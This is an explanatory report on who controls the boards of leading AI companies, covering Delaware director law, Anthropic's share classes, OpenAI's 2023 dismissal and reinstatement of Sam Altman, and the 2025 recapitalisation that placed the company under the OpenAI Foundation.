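# Founder control and outside-appointed directors on the boards of AI companies

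## How directors are chosen and what makes one independent

A board of directors has legal authority over a company. Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve mergers, share issues and other large decisions. They keep their seats for as long as the people with the votes want them there. At several of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, the founders have many or most of those votes. Some of these companies have also given an outside body, such as a nonprofit foundation or a trust, the power to choose directors, partly as a check on founders and investors. The strength of this check depends on points of company law that are easy to miss from outside, so two boards with the same members can have quite different power over the same founder.

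### What a board does and who elects it

Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts every corporation under the management of its board, unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding document, or charter) provides otherwise. Directors normally act by majority vote at a meeting, and a majority of the board makes a quorum. They can also act without a meeting, but generally only if every director consents. A narrow majority that wants to dismiss a chief executive therefore has to hold a meeting. The statute leaves the choice of officers, including the chief executive, to the bylaws or the board. Usually the board chooses, but a company's bylaws may say otherwise.

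Shareholders elect the directors, usually at an annual meeting and from a list of candidates nominated by the sitting board. Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director between elections, with or without cause. Delaware lets them act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. If the board has staggered terms, however, only some of the seats come up for election each year, and shareholders can remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. A founder with most of the votes may then need two annual elections to replace most of the board.

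Many founders hold supervoting stock, which gives them a larger share of the votes than of the company's equity. A founder who owns a tenth of a company in ten-vote shares, while everyone else holds one-vote shares, outvotes all the other shareholders combined by 100 to 90. A charter can also give one class of stock an appointment right, the legal power to elect a director to a given seat. This right usually includes the power of removal, because under the Delaware Code only the class that elected a director votes on removing that director without cause. A director whose seat depends on the founders' votes is a founder-appointed director, even if that director is not a founder. The charter may also give some directors more votes than others, so the group with the most seats may not have the most votes.

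Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the preliminary prospectus for the stock-market listing of the company, which makes the Claude AI models. It sets out five classes of common stock and shows how much shareholders' voting power can differ from their financial stake.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on the company's money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
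| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where law requires | Same as Class A |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| T | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |

### What directors owe, and who can sue them

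Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whoever elected them. Care means informing themselves before they decide. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's benefit and keeping their private interests out of their decisions. In an ordinary Delaware company, the purpose of these duties is to increase the company's long-term value for its shareholders. Directors may look after employees or the public only so far as doing so serves that purpose.

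A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the company's directors to balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

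Shareholders in an ordinary company can enforce directors' duties through a derivative suit, a claim against the directors on the company's behalf. Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for these suits, according to the legal textbook site Open Casebook. But to sue over the balancing duty in a public benefit corporation, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At a private company worth $300 billion, 2% comes to $6 billion, so very few investors could bring a case. If the same company were listed, plaintiffs would need only $2 million in shares.

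The public cannot sue on this ground because, under the Delaware Code, directors expressly owe no duty to outsiders on account of their interest in the public benefit. So if the directors of an AI company neglected its stated mission, only shareholders could sue them for failing to balance, and shareholders are the group most likely to gain from the neglect. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose. But the board chooses the objectives and measures, and the company need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

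Nearly two dozen public benefit corporations trade on public markets or plan to soon, but there is still little case law on their directors' duties, according to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a note by the law firm Weil. The most useful decision so far is *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Cook, 2026), from July 2026. In it, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery considered for the first time how these directors must behave when control of the company changes hands.

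MPower, a company that lends to international students, was short of the cash that its own lenders required it to hold. Two investment funds already owned about a quarter of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt. They offered $20 million in new financing, on terms that would raise their stake to nearly 85%. A committee of three directors, whose independence from the funds nobody disputed, approved a deal with the funds. Shareholders with more than half of the stock had written to the board to object and ask for a vote, but they never got one.

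Cook dismissed the shareholders' suit. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best price they can reasonably get. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the other interests. Under the statute's safe harbour, a balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, free of personal interest, and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. The plaintiffs had argued that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerns only the shareholders' money, and had alleged nothing about how it treated the other interests. Their complaint was weak, and they conceded that they could not show gross negligence. Cook left open whether courts should examine sales of control at these companies more strictly, so a better-prepared suit might get further.

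Still, directors' discretion looks wide. A director who wants to hold back a profitable product for the sake of the public has legal protection for doing so, and one who would rather go along with the founder has much the same protection, provided that the decision is informed and disinterested.

### The Nasdaq test

Lawsuits come after the event. Stock exchanges try to deal with the problem earlier, through rules on who may sit on the board. Nasdaq requires most listed American companies to have a majority of independent directors. An independent director, in its rules, is someone who is not an executive or employee of the company and who has no relationship that, in the opinion of the board, would interfere with independent judgement. Certain ties rule a person out whatever the board thinks. These bright-line exclusions cover a director in any of the following positions:

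- The company employs the director or did so in the past three years, or it employed a close relative as an executive officer in that time.
- The director or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company within any twelve months of the past three years, leaving aside board fees and a few other items.
- The director or a close relative is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organisation that does substantial business with the company. Substantial means payments, in this or any of the past three financial years, above 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more.
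- The director or a close relative is an executive officer of another business, and one of the company's own executives sat on that business's pay committee in the past three years.
- The director or a close relative is a partner at the company's outside auditor, or worked on its audit in the past three years.

The board should use its own judgment about ties that no bright-line rule covers, such as an old friendship with the founder, a stake in the founder's other ventures, or the hope of a later job. But the directors making that judgment may owe their own seats to the founder. Nasdaq also does not treat owning stock as disqualifying in itself, so a partner at a venture capital firm with a large holding can count as independent.

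Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some of these rules. A company is controlled if a single person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. It does not need a majority of independent directors, an independent pay committee or independent control over board nominations. It must still have an audit committee made up of independent directors, and its independent directors must still meet regularly on their own. Anthropic describes itself in its prospectus as a controlled company. The exemptions are optional, so a controlled company can still keep a mostly independent board.

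The larger problem with the test is that it measures a director's ties to the company and its management, but not the director's dependence on whoever appointed them. Delaware law is similar. One of the two funds in the MPower case, Tilden Park, had two designees on the board. They stayed out of the board's first vote on the offer, but according to the complaint, one of them then argued against letting shareholders vote on the deal. The plaintiffs called him conflicted. Cook answered that being designated by a party to a transaction does not by itself create a conflict, which Delaware's legislature had also written into the statute in 2025.

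A court deciding one transaction can reasonably presume that a director is independent of the founder who elected them. Somebody has to elect every director, and if election alone compromised a person's judgement, nobody could count as independent. Directors also have reputations to protect, and they owe their duties to the company whoever chose them. But the presumption is a poor guide to whether a director will stand up to a founder year after year, when the founder decides whether that director keeps the seat.

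A director can be independent of the founders, of investors, or of the body that appoints them, and one kind of independence does not guarantee the others. A director is independent of the founders if they neither pay the director nor control the seat. That director could still work for a large investor, who may want a faster product launch even more than the founders do. A trust with no financial stake may choose directors who owe nothing to founders or investors but who would lose their seats if they displeased the trustees. This is not obviously a defect, because a director whom nobody could remove would not be accountable to anyone.

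### One board under three rules

An invented company illustrates the difference. It has seven directors with one vote each and no staggered terms. The founder is chief executive, sits on the board and holds most of the general shareholder vote. Under the bylaws, the board chooses the chief executive. The other six directors all pass Nasdaq's independence test.

Suppose first that the founder elects all seven directors. Four of them can still validly dismiss the founder as chief executive. But the founder remains the controlling shareholder and, if the charter allows written consents, can replace those four the same day with friendlier directors. The new board can then reappoint the founder, so in practice the dismissal lasts only if the founder accepts it. The four may still think it worth doing, to put their objection on record or to expose the founder to public criticism for staying.

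If an outside trust elects four of the seven directors through its own class of stock and the founder elects three, the trust's four directors can dismiss the founder as chief executive. They are a quorum even if the other three stay away from the meeting. The founder cannot reverse the decision by removing them without cause, because only the trust can vote to do that. The founder's majority of the general vote may still block a merger, but it cannot win the job back. However, the founder's three directors can defeat the motion if one of the trust's four sides with them or if the trust has left one of its seats empty. The trustees cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves. If their four directors refuse to act, the trustees have to replace them with others who may be more willing.

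In the final case, the trust keeps its four seats but the founder can abolish the trust. This power is an override, a vote by which shareholders, founders or employees can change or end an outside body's appointment right. (The charter would have to provide for it, since Delaware by default gives a class of stock its own vote on charter amendments that would harm its rights.) The four directors can still dismiss the founder. If the override takes effect at once and the four seats pass to the general vote, the founder can respond by abolishing the trust and electing all seven directors again. If it needs a year's notice, the dismissal stands for a year, and by then the company may have grown used to someone else running it.

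It is debatable how well a trust of this kind limits a founder's control. Abolishing it would be conspicuous, and a founder might never try for fear of how employees, customers or regulators would react. But trustees who know that the founder can abolish the trust have a reason to choose directors the founder likes, and the founder then has no reason to abolish it. An override that has never been used may therefore still matter, and its lack of use is only weak evidence that it does not.

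The same seven people could sit on the board under each of these rules, and the Nasdaq test would give the same result every time. Even the rules for electing directors may not determine who controls the company, because contracts can limit the board's power. MPower's agreement with the two funds lets them appoint seven directors between them, and it also requires both funds' written consent before the company hires or fires management employees.

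### Four questions

To assess a board that is meant as a check on founders, one needs to know who appoints each director, who can remove that director and on what grounds, who can change the rule by amending the charter or using an override, and what information the appointee gets.

Independence also depends on knowledge, because directors mostly see what managers show them. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, which is sensible, since part-time directors could hardly do their work otherwise. Directors also have a legal right to inspect the company's books, but this is of limited use to someone who does not know there is anything to look for. Trustees who choose directors but are not directors themselves have even less access to information. They may hear of a problem only if the company has agreed to tell them or one of their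 appointees decides to tell them.

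## OpenAI in 2023: outside directors dismiss a founder

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it added a for-profit company that could raise money from investors but capped their returns, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. Microsoft committed about $13 billion but had no seat on that board, according to OPB's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023). A nonprofit has no owners, so the directors filled vacancies themselves, and nobody outside the board could vote them out.

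Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, lacked the protection that supervoting stock gives other founders. In November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed him, and no shareholder had the votes to overrule them. By the night of 21 November, four days after the board announced his dismissal, he had his job back and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

### Six directors and three empty seats

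| Director | Position in November 2023 | Route to the board | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Co-founder | Off the board until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chair of the board | Co-founder | Off the board, back in his job |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Co-founder | Off the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | On the board by the end of 2021 | Stayed on the board |
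| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre | Joined in autumn 2021 | Off the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Joined in November 2018 | Off the board |

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. Lawyers in later litigation called the other three directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, the independent directors, meaning independent of OpenAI's management. McCauley testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she had joined "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner joined at about the time that Holden Karnofsky left. Karnofsky had a conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. He and Toner both had ties to Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, reasonably guesses that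 Karnofsky picked her for his seat.

Early in 2023 the board still had nine members. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March because he had also co-founded a competitor, Inflection AI. Within months the board was down to six members, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board*. Will Hurd, a former congressman, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Musk's companies, had also left.

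Altman was trying to add directors, but the board could not agree on any. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, summarises a New York Times report that the members had been fighting for over a year, partly about who should replace those who had left. The board had three insiders and three outsiders, so any new director could have given one side a majority, which probably made agreement harder.

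Departures had shrunk the board from nine members to six, which reduced the votes needed to dismiss a chief executive from five to four. Sutskever, who cast the fourth vote, said in a sworn deposition in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it had not seemed feasible until the departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

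A majority of the board could also remove an outside director, so the three founders would have needed one more vote to remove Toner. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman rebuked her for it, according to The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023). Sutskever testified that he and Altman discussed asking her to leave, and that he supported the idea at one point. Toner says Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. She was still a director a few weeks later, when she helped remove two of the founders from the board.

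### From the vote to the return

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her (Fortune, 2026). After further talks, the independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots, most likely through D'Angelo. He wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

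On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document ending Altman's employment, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). That evening they told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. The next day she told Microsoft, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, according to court exhibits examined by the technology news site GeekWire. The board told Altman at noon and announced his departure. It said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work, as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. The head of research and several other researchers resigned after him.

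On Saturday Brad Lightcap, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff in a memo that the decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" or to the company's financial or safety practices (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's lawyers spent the day preparing a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to employ Altman and anyone who came with him. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, including matching their unvested equity.

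Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic's people in charge. He did not know who had approached whom. He opposed the idea, remembered Toner as the most supportive, and said the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Microsoft might have stopped a merger anyway, because as the dominant investor it held an effective veto over mergers and changes of structure at the for-profit company.

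On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that night that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. When Altman texted Murati at about 2:30 a.m. to ask how things were going, she answered that they were "directionally very bad."

On Monday employees were signing a letter threatening to quit and join Altman at Microsoft unless the board gave way. More than 750 people signed within days. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Many employees also had money at stake. Press reports at the time described a planned sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which seemed unlikely to go ahead if the staff left.

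By Tuesday the argument was about who would sit on the next board. Altman proposed Bret Taylor, a technology executive, Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not as a director. He texted Microsoft's executives for their views. Nadella objected to two other candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, and acknowledged at trial that he did so because of their ties to Google and Amazon, GeekWire reported. He also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions. The outcome partly supports this account. Only one of the 14 people Microsoft suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, ever joined the board, and she did so later, according to Lopatto (2026). Summers got a seat although Microsoft's president thought him "too risky". Still, Microsoft had no right to appoint directors, and it was commenting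 on candidates for the nonprofit's board during the negotiations, at the invitation of the man the nonprofit had just dismissed.

### The review and the sworn testimony

As part of the settlement, the new board investigated the dismissal. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report itself.

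WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, and that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. It did not attribute the decision to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It criticised the directors for acting hastily, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

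A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without proving misconduct so bad that it had no choice, so WilmerHale's finding does not settle whether the removal was reasonable or a mistake. The new board drew its own conclusion, declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and gave Altman back his seat as a director. Two of the three people who had commissioned or received the review owed their seats to a slate Altman had proposed. Sutskever said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. Without the full report, though, outsiders cannot check how well the summary reflects the evidence.

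Toner gave her side in a podcast in May 2024. According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said that Altman had kept three kinds of information from the directors:

- He did not tell them in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They learned of it on Twitter.
- He did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund with the company's name on it, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
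- He gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

The third item seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the cause, but the two accounts may be compatible. Directors can lose trust in someone because of what he told them about safety checks without thinking that a given product is dangerous.

Most of this later came up under oath in Musk's lawsuit. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner said she had not been surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. Responding to the wider charge, he spoke of "misunderstandings" and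 testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Murati, whose screenshots had filled the memo, said that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she described her concerns as "completely management related".

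Four people who worked closely with Altman or supervised him have said under oath that they could not rely on his word. Their accounts were not independent, since much of Sutskever's case repeated Murati's. He had not checked her material with the colleagues it mentioned. For example, he wrote about Altman's conduct over the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, and later realised that he knew about it only second-hand. When asked why he had not spoken to the people involved, he said that it had not occurred to him. He also still held a stake in OpenAI and believed that the company was probably paying his lawyers. These ties make his testimony against its chief executive somewhat more credible and his criticism of the old board somewhat less credible.

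An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had sued over the alleged betrayal of OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

### Why the dismissal did not last

One common explanation is that the board explained itself badly, and the evidence for this is strong. Shear, whom the directors had chosen as interim chief executive, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to the news summary *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Nadella testified that nobody ever gave him a specific reason. Hoffman, who had sat on the board until that March, said weeks after the dismissal, "I still don't think we fully know", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Former OpenAI Director Says He Is Still Unsure*.

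The directors explained their reasons to Murati over the weekend. Toner testified that Murati could have given the decision legitimacy by telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to it, but Murati would not. In Toner's words, she was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". This is perhaps a little unfair, because complaining about one's boss is not the same as asking for his dismissal, and Murati had less than a day's warning that she would have to take his place.

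It is hard to say how much a better statement would have helped. In their letter, the employees criticized how the board had handled the dismissal, so a proper account of the evidence might have kept some of them from signing. But the best evidence came from Murati, who had sided with Altman by Monday. The board could hardly have published the memo without exposing her and drawing attention to how little of it anyone had verified.

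Even with a better statement, employees could still have left, and this probably mattered most. OpenAI's value lay largely in its researchers, who could resign, and its technology, which Microsoft already had a commercial licence to use. With a subsidiary ready and $25 billion in view, staff could threaten to leave at little risk. The board kept its legal authority throughout, but mass resignations would have left it with little to control. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

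Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology" (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). He called hiring them "definitely not my preferred thing", but thought it better than watching them go to a competitor. Whether or not Microsoft wanted Altman back at OpenAI, its offer made his return more likely because it removed the main drawback of quitting.

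The number of people prepared to leave mattered here as well. According to the New York Times report that Willison quotes, several researchers went to the board in 2021 to try to push Altman out and, when they failed, left to found Anthropic. The board let them go. Two years later a far larger group threatened to leave in support of Altman, and the directors gave in.

The directors' dependence on Altman for information contributed less directly. McCauley testified that the whole structure relied on management to keep the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner and McCauley did not work at OpenAI, and Sutskever saw them there about as often as the board met. They had no obvious way to investigate Altman without his finding out. This helps explain the secrecy, the haste and the reliance on a single memo, which became the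 main complaints against them. Their dependence on Altman also left them with few allies. Sutskever had expected the staff not "to feel strongly either way", and a board with its own contacts among employees would have known that this was wrong.

The split among the founders explains the dismissal better than it explains the reversal. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an email that weekend that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds" with Altman (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). Without Sutskever, the outsiders had three votes out of six and could not have dismissed Altman. When Sutskever changed his mind on Monday, the three outsiders could still outvote him because Altman and Brockman were already off the board, but they lost the only member of their majority whom the researchers knew well. That morning Murati texted Scott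 that they were "close to having the board resign", citing Sutskever's signature as evidence.

### The argument that the reversal was right

Many people think the employees corrected a bad decision. Within days of Altman's dismissal, governance specialists told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI's approach had been a mess, whether or not the dismissal was justified. Nadella called the board's handling of it "amateur city". Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed, later said the process was rushed and the board inexperienced.

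The argument concerns accountability as well as competence. The four directors answered to no shareholders, members or voters. They had put hundreds of people's livelihoods at risk by relying on a memo they had not checked, and within a day or two they were discussing a merger with a competitor. Sutskever recalls that when the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Her answer is a defensible reading of a nonprofit's duties, since a charity exists to serve its purpose and not to preserve itself. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but he did not think OpenAI was in them. Someone had to be able to tell such a board that it was wrong, and only the people who could quit were in a position to do so.

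This is persuasive about the process but less so about the result, because the people who forced the reversal had interests of their own: employees held equity, Microsoft had billions invested, and Altman wanted his job back. None of them represented the public, for whose benefit the nonprofit existed. According to McCauley, the directors also heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup", so the information staff were acting on was not neutral. Nor does a hasty process show that the judgement was wrong. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board should not accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour and he was assuming their version of the facts, but the principle is ordinary.

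Altman returned before anyone had carried out the inquiry that the directors had skipped, and it then took place under a board he had helped to choose. If the aim had been only to correct the directors' haste, he could have stayed away during the inquiry. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the candidates he had suggested for the board had a safety background. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

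## OpenAI since 2025: a foundation that appoints the company's board

Less than a year after Altman's return, OpenAI was planning to take the business out of the nonprofit's control. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the company entirely, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024. She and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, had a say because state attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. In 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the revised plan, known as the recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025.

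### What the Foundation holds

The recapitalisation turned the business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Investors now own ordinary stock with no cap on their returns. The Foundation has a 26% stake, according to OpenAI, and a warrant for significant additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the recapitalisation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have cut the stake to about 22% while raising its value to about $190 billion.

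The Foundation controls the company's board through a special class of shares, called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares. The Foundation's quarter of the ordinary votes would not be enough alone to elect a board.

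It is less clear whether the Foundation alone can remove directors. Both states' terms give it the power to remove them, but the word "sole" applies only to its power to appoint, so shareholders may also be able to vote directors out. One provision of the memorandum suggests this. The Foundation can veto new shares that vote on the election of directors, except for some issues of Class B stock, and that exception would have little purpose if Class B holders had no say over directors. The memorandum does not set out a removal vote or its threshold, so the answer depends on the company's charter. If shareholders can remove directors, they still cannot appoint replacements, but the Foundation would have some reason to choose people whom investors would tolerate.

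The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell its main assets, or amend its charter in a way that specifically harms Class N stock. The memorandum gives founders and employees no power to override the Foundation. The Foundation can give up its Class N stock only if its own board decides to. Control of the company therefore depends on who sits on that board.

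### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

By late October 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors. In September, Not For Private Gain had counted six of the first ten as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market.

| Foundation director | Also on the company's board? | Business ties in the coalition's check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Yes | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
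| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
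| David Vélez | Yes | Head of the bank Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Head of the bank BNY, a customer |
| Zico Kolter | No | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No, but attends as a non-voting observer | Joined after the check |

All nine of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's eleven-member board. When the Foundation votes on whether to keep a company director, the voters therefore include that director and the director's eight colleagues. With all eleven present, a majority is six, so Kolter and Christiano, the other two Foundation directors, would need the support of four of the nine.

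The nine also owe different duties on each board. As Foundation directors they owe loyalty to the charity, its mission and the public, while as directors of a public benefit corporation they would normally balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests and other interests. The company's charter removes this difference on safety and security, where directors may consider only the mission. The two roles can conflict on everything else. For example, the company must lend the Foundation whatever staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. But nearly all of that board's members are also directors of the company, and in that role they would want to keep its costs down.

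One advantage of overlap is that directors who sit on both boards see the company's plans and accounts at first hand. In 2023 the outside directors knew little about the company they controlled, and they suffered for it. Many ordinary parent companies put their own people on a subsidiary's board for the same reason, and this does little harm when their interests align. Here, however, the parent is a charity and the subsidiary has investors who expect a return. The memorandum's main remedy is annual training for the shared directors on their two sets of duties, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

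### The attorneys general's conditions

In exchange for not objecting, the two attorneys general obtained about twenty commitments. Bonta said that his concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized", in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). These are the commitments that bear most directly on control of the board:

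| Commitment | Deadline | Position in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent directors are a majority of the company's board | None stated | Met on a narrow definition, which critics dispute |
| Only independent directors sit on the company's audit, pay and nominating committees | None stated | No public confirmation by early September |
| The chair of the Safety and Security Committee sits only on the Foundation's board | From the recapitalisation | Met by Kolter |
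| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | 28 October 2026 | Christiano, appointed on 9 September |
| The company publishes a report on progress towards its mission | At least once a year | None by early September; unconfirmed since |
| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes | Before each change | No known case by early September |

The notice rule covers a change of control, a new mission, the loss of the Foundation's right to appoint the company's board, and a move of either headquarters out of California. Delaware must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes.

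According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI systems with human interests until 2021 and later founded a nonprofit in the same field. His appointment came seven weeks before the deadline. It satisfies Delaware's version of the condition, under which the Foundation's board needs at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. California's version is narrower and requires at least one "current NFP director", besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means in office when the parties signed in October 2025, an existing director had to step down from the company's board, and none of the shared directors did. If it means in office at the deadline, Christiano counts. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, by campaigners hostile to OpenAI, treats the condition as met, though it calls this the bare minimum. Moving an existing director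 would have reduced the number of people with two roles, whereas adding Christiano left all nine in place.

The commitment on independent directors is easier to meet than it looks. To count as independent, a director must not work for OpenAI and must have no relationship that the company's own board thinks could compromise their judgement. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so the other eight might qualify. On the coalition's stricter view, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman have no listed tie.

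The coalition's list mixes strong ties with weak ones. Taylor's company builds its product on OpenAI's models. Vélez and Vince run large banks that buy from OpenAI, but the banks' payments may well be too small a share of OpenAI's revenue to disqualify either man under Nasdaq's rules. The two joined in July 2026 and have a clearer link to a stock market listing. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that they brought Wall Street experience as OpenAI considered going public in 2027.

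### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's strongest tool, apart from appointing directors, is a committee of its board. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, with Taylor as chair and Altman among the four founding members (OpenAI, 2024). Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later and now chairs it. Not For Private Gain describes the members as part-time directors, which would exclude Altman. Christiano joined the committee in September 2026.

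The committee reviews safety and security across OpenAI, including the company. It can require protective measures, up to halting the release of a model, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Under the memorandum, a contract is also to give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of a safety and security decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee must approve a risky training run or an internal test. Halting a release, the strongest measure the memorandum names, would not prevent damage that a model causes before its release.

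Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus any further safety information that goes to them. He is much better placed than Toner and McCauley were, but he has a right only to what reaches the company's board, which does not help him if managers do not tell the board about an incident.

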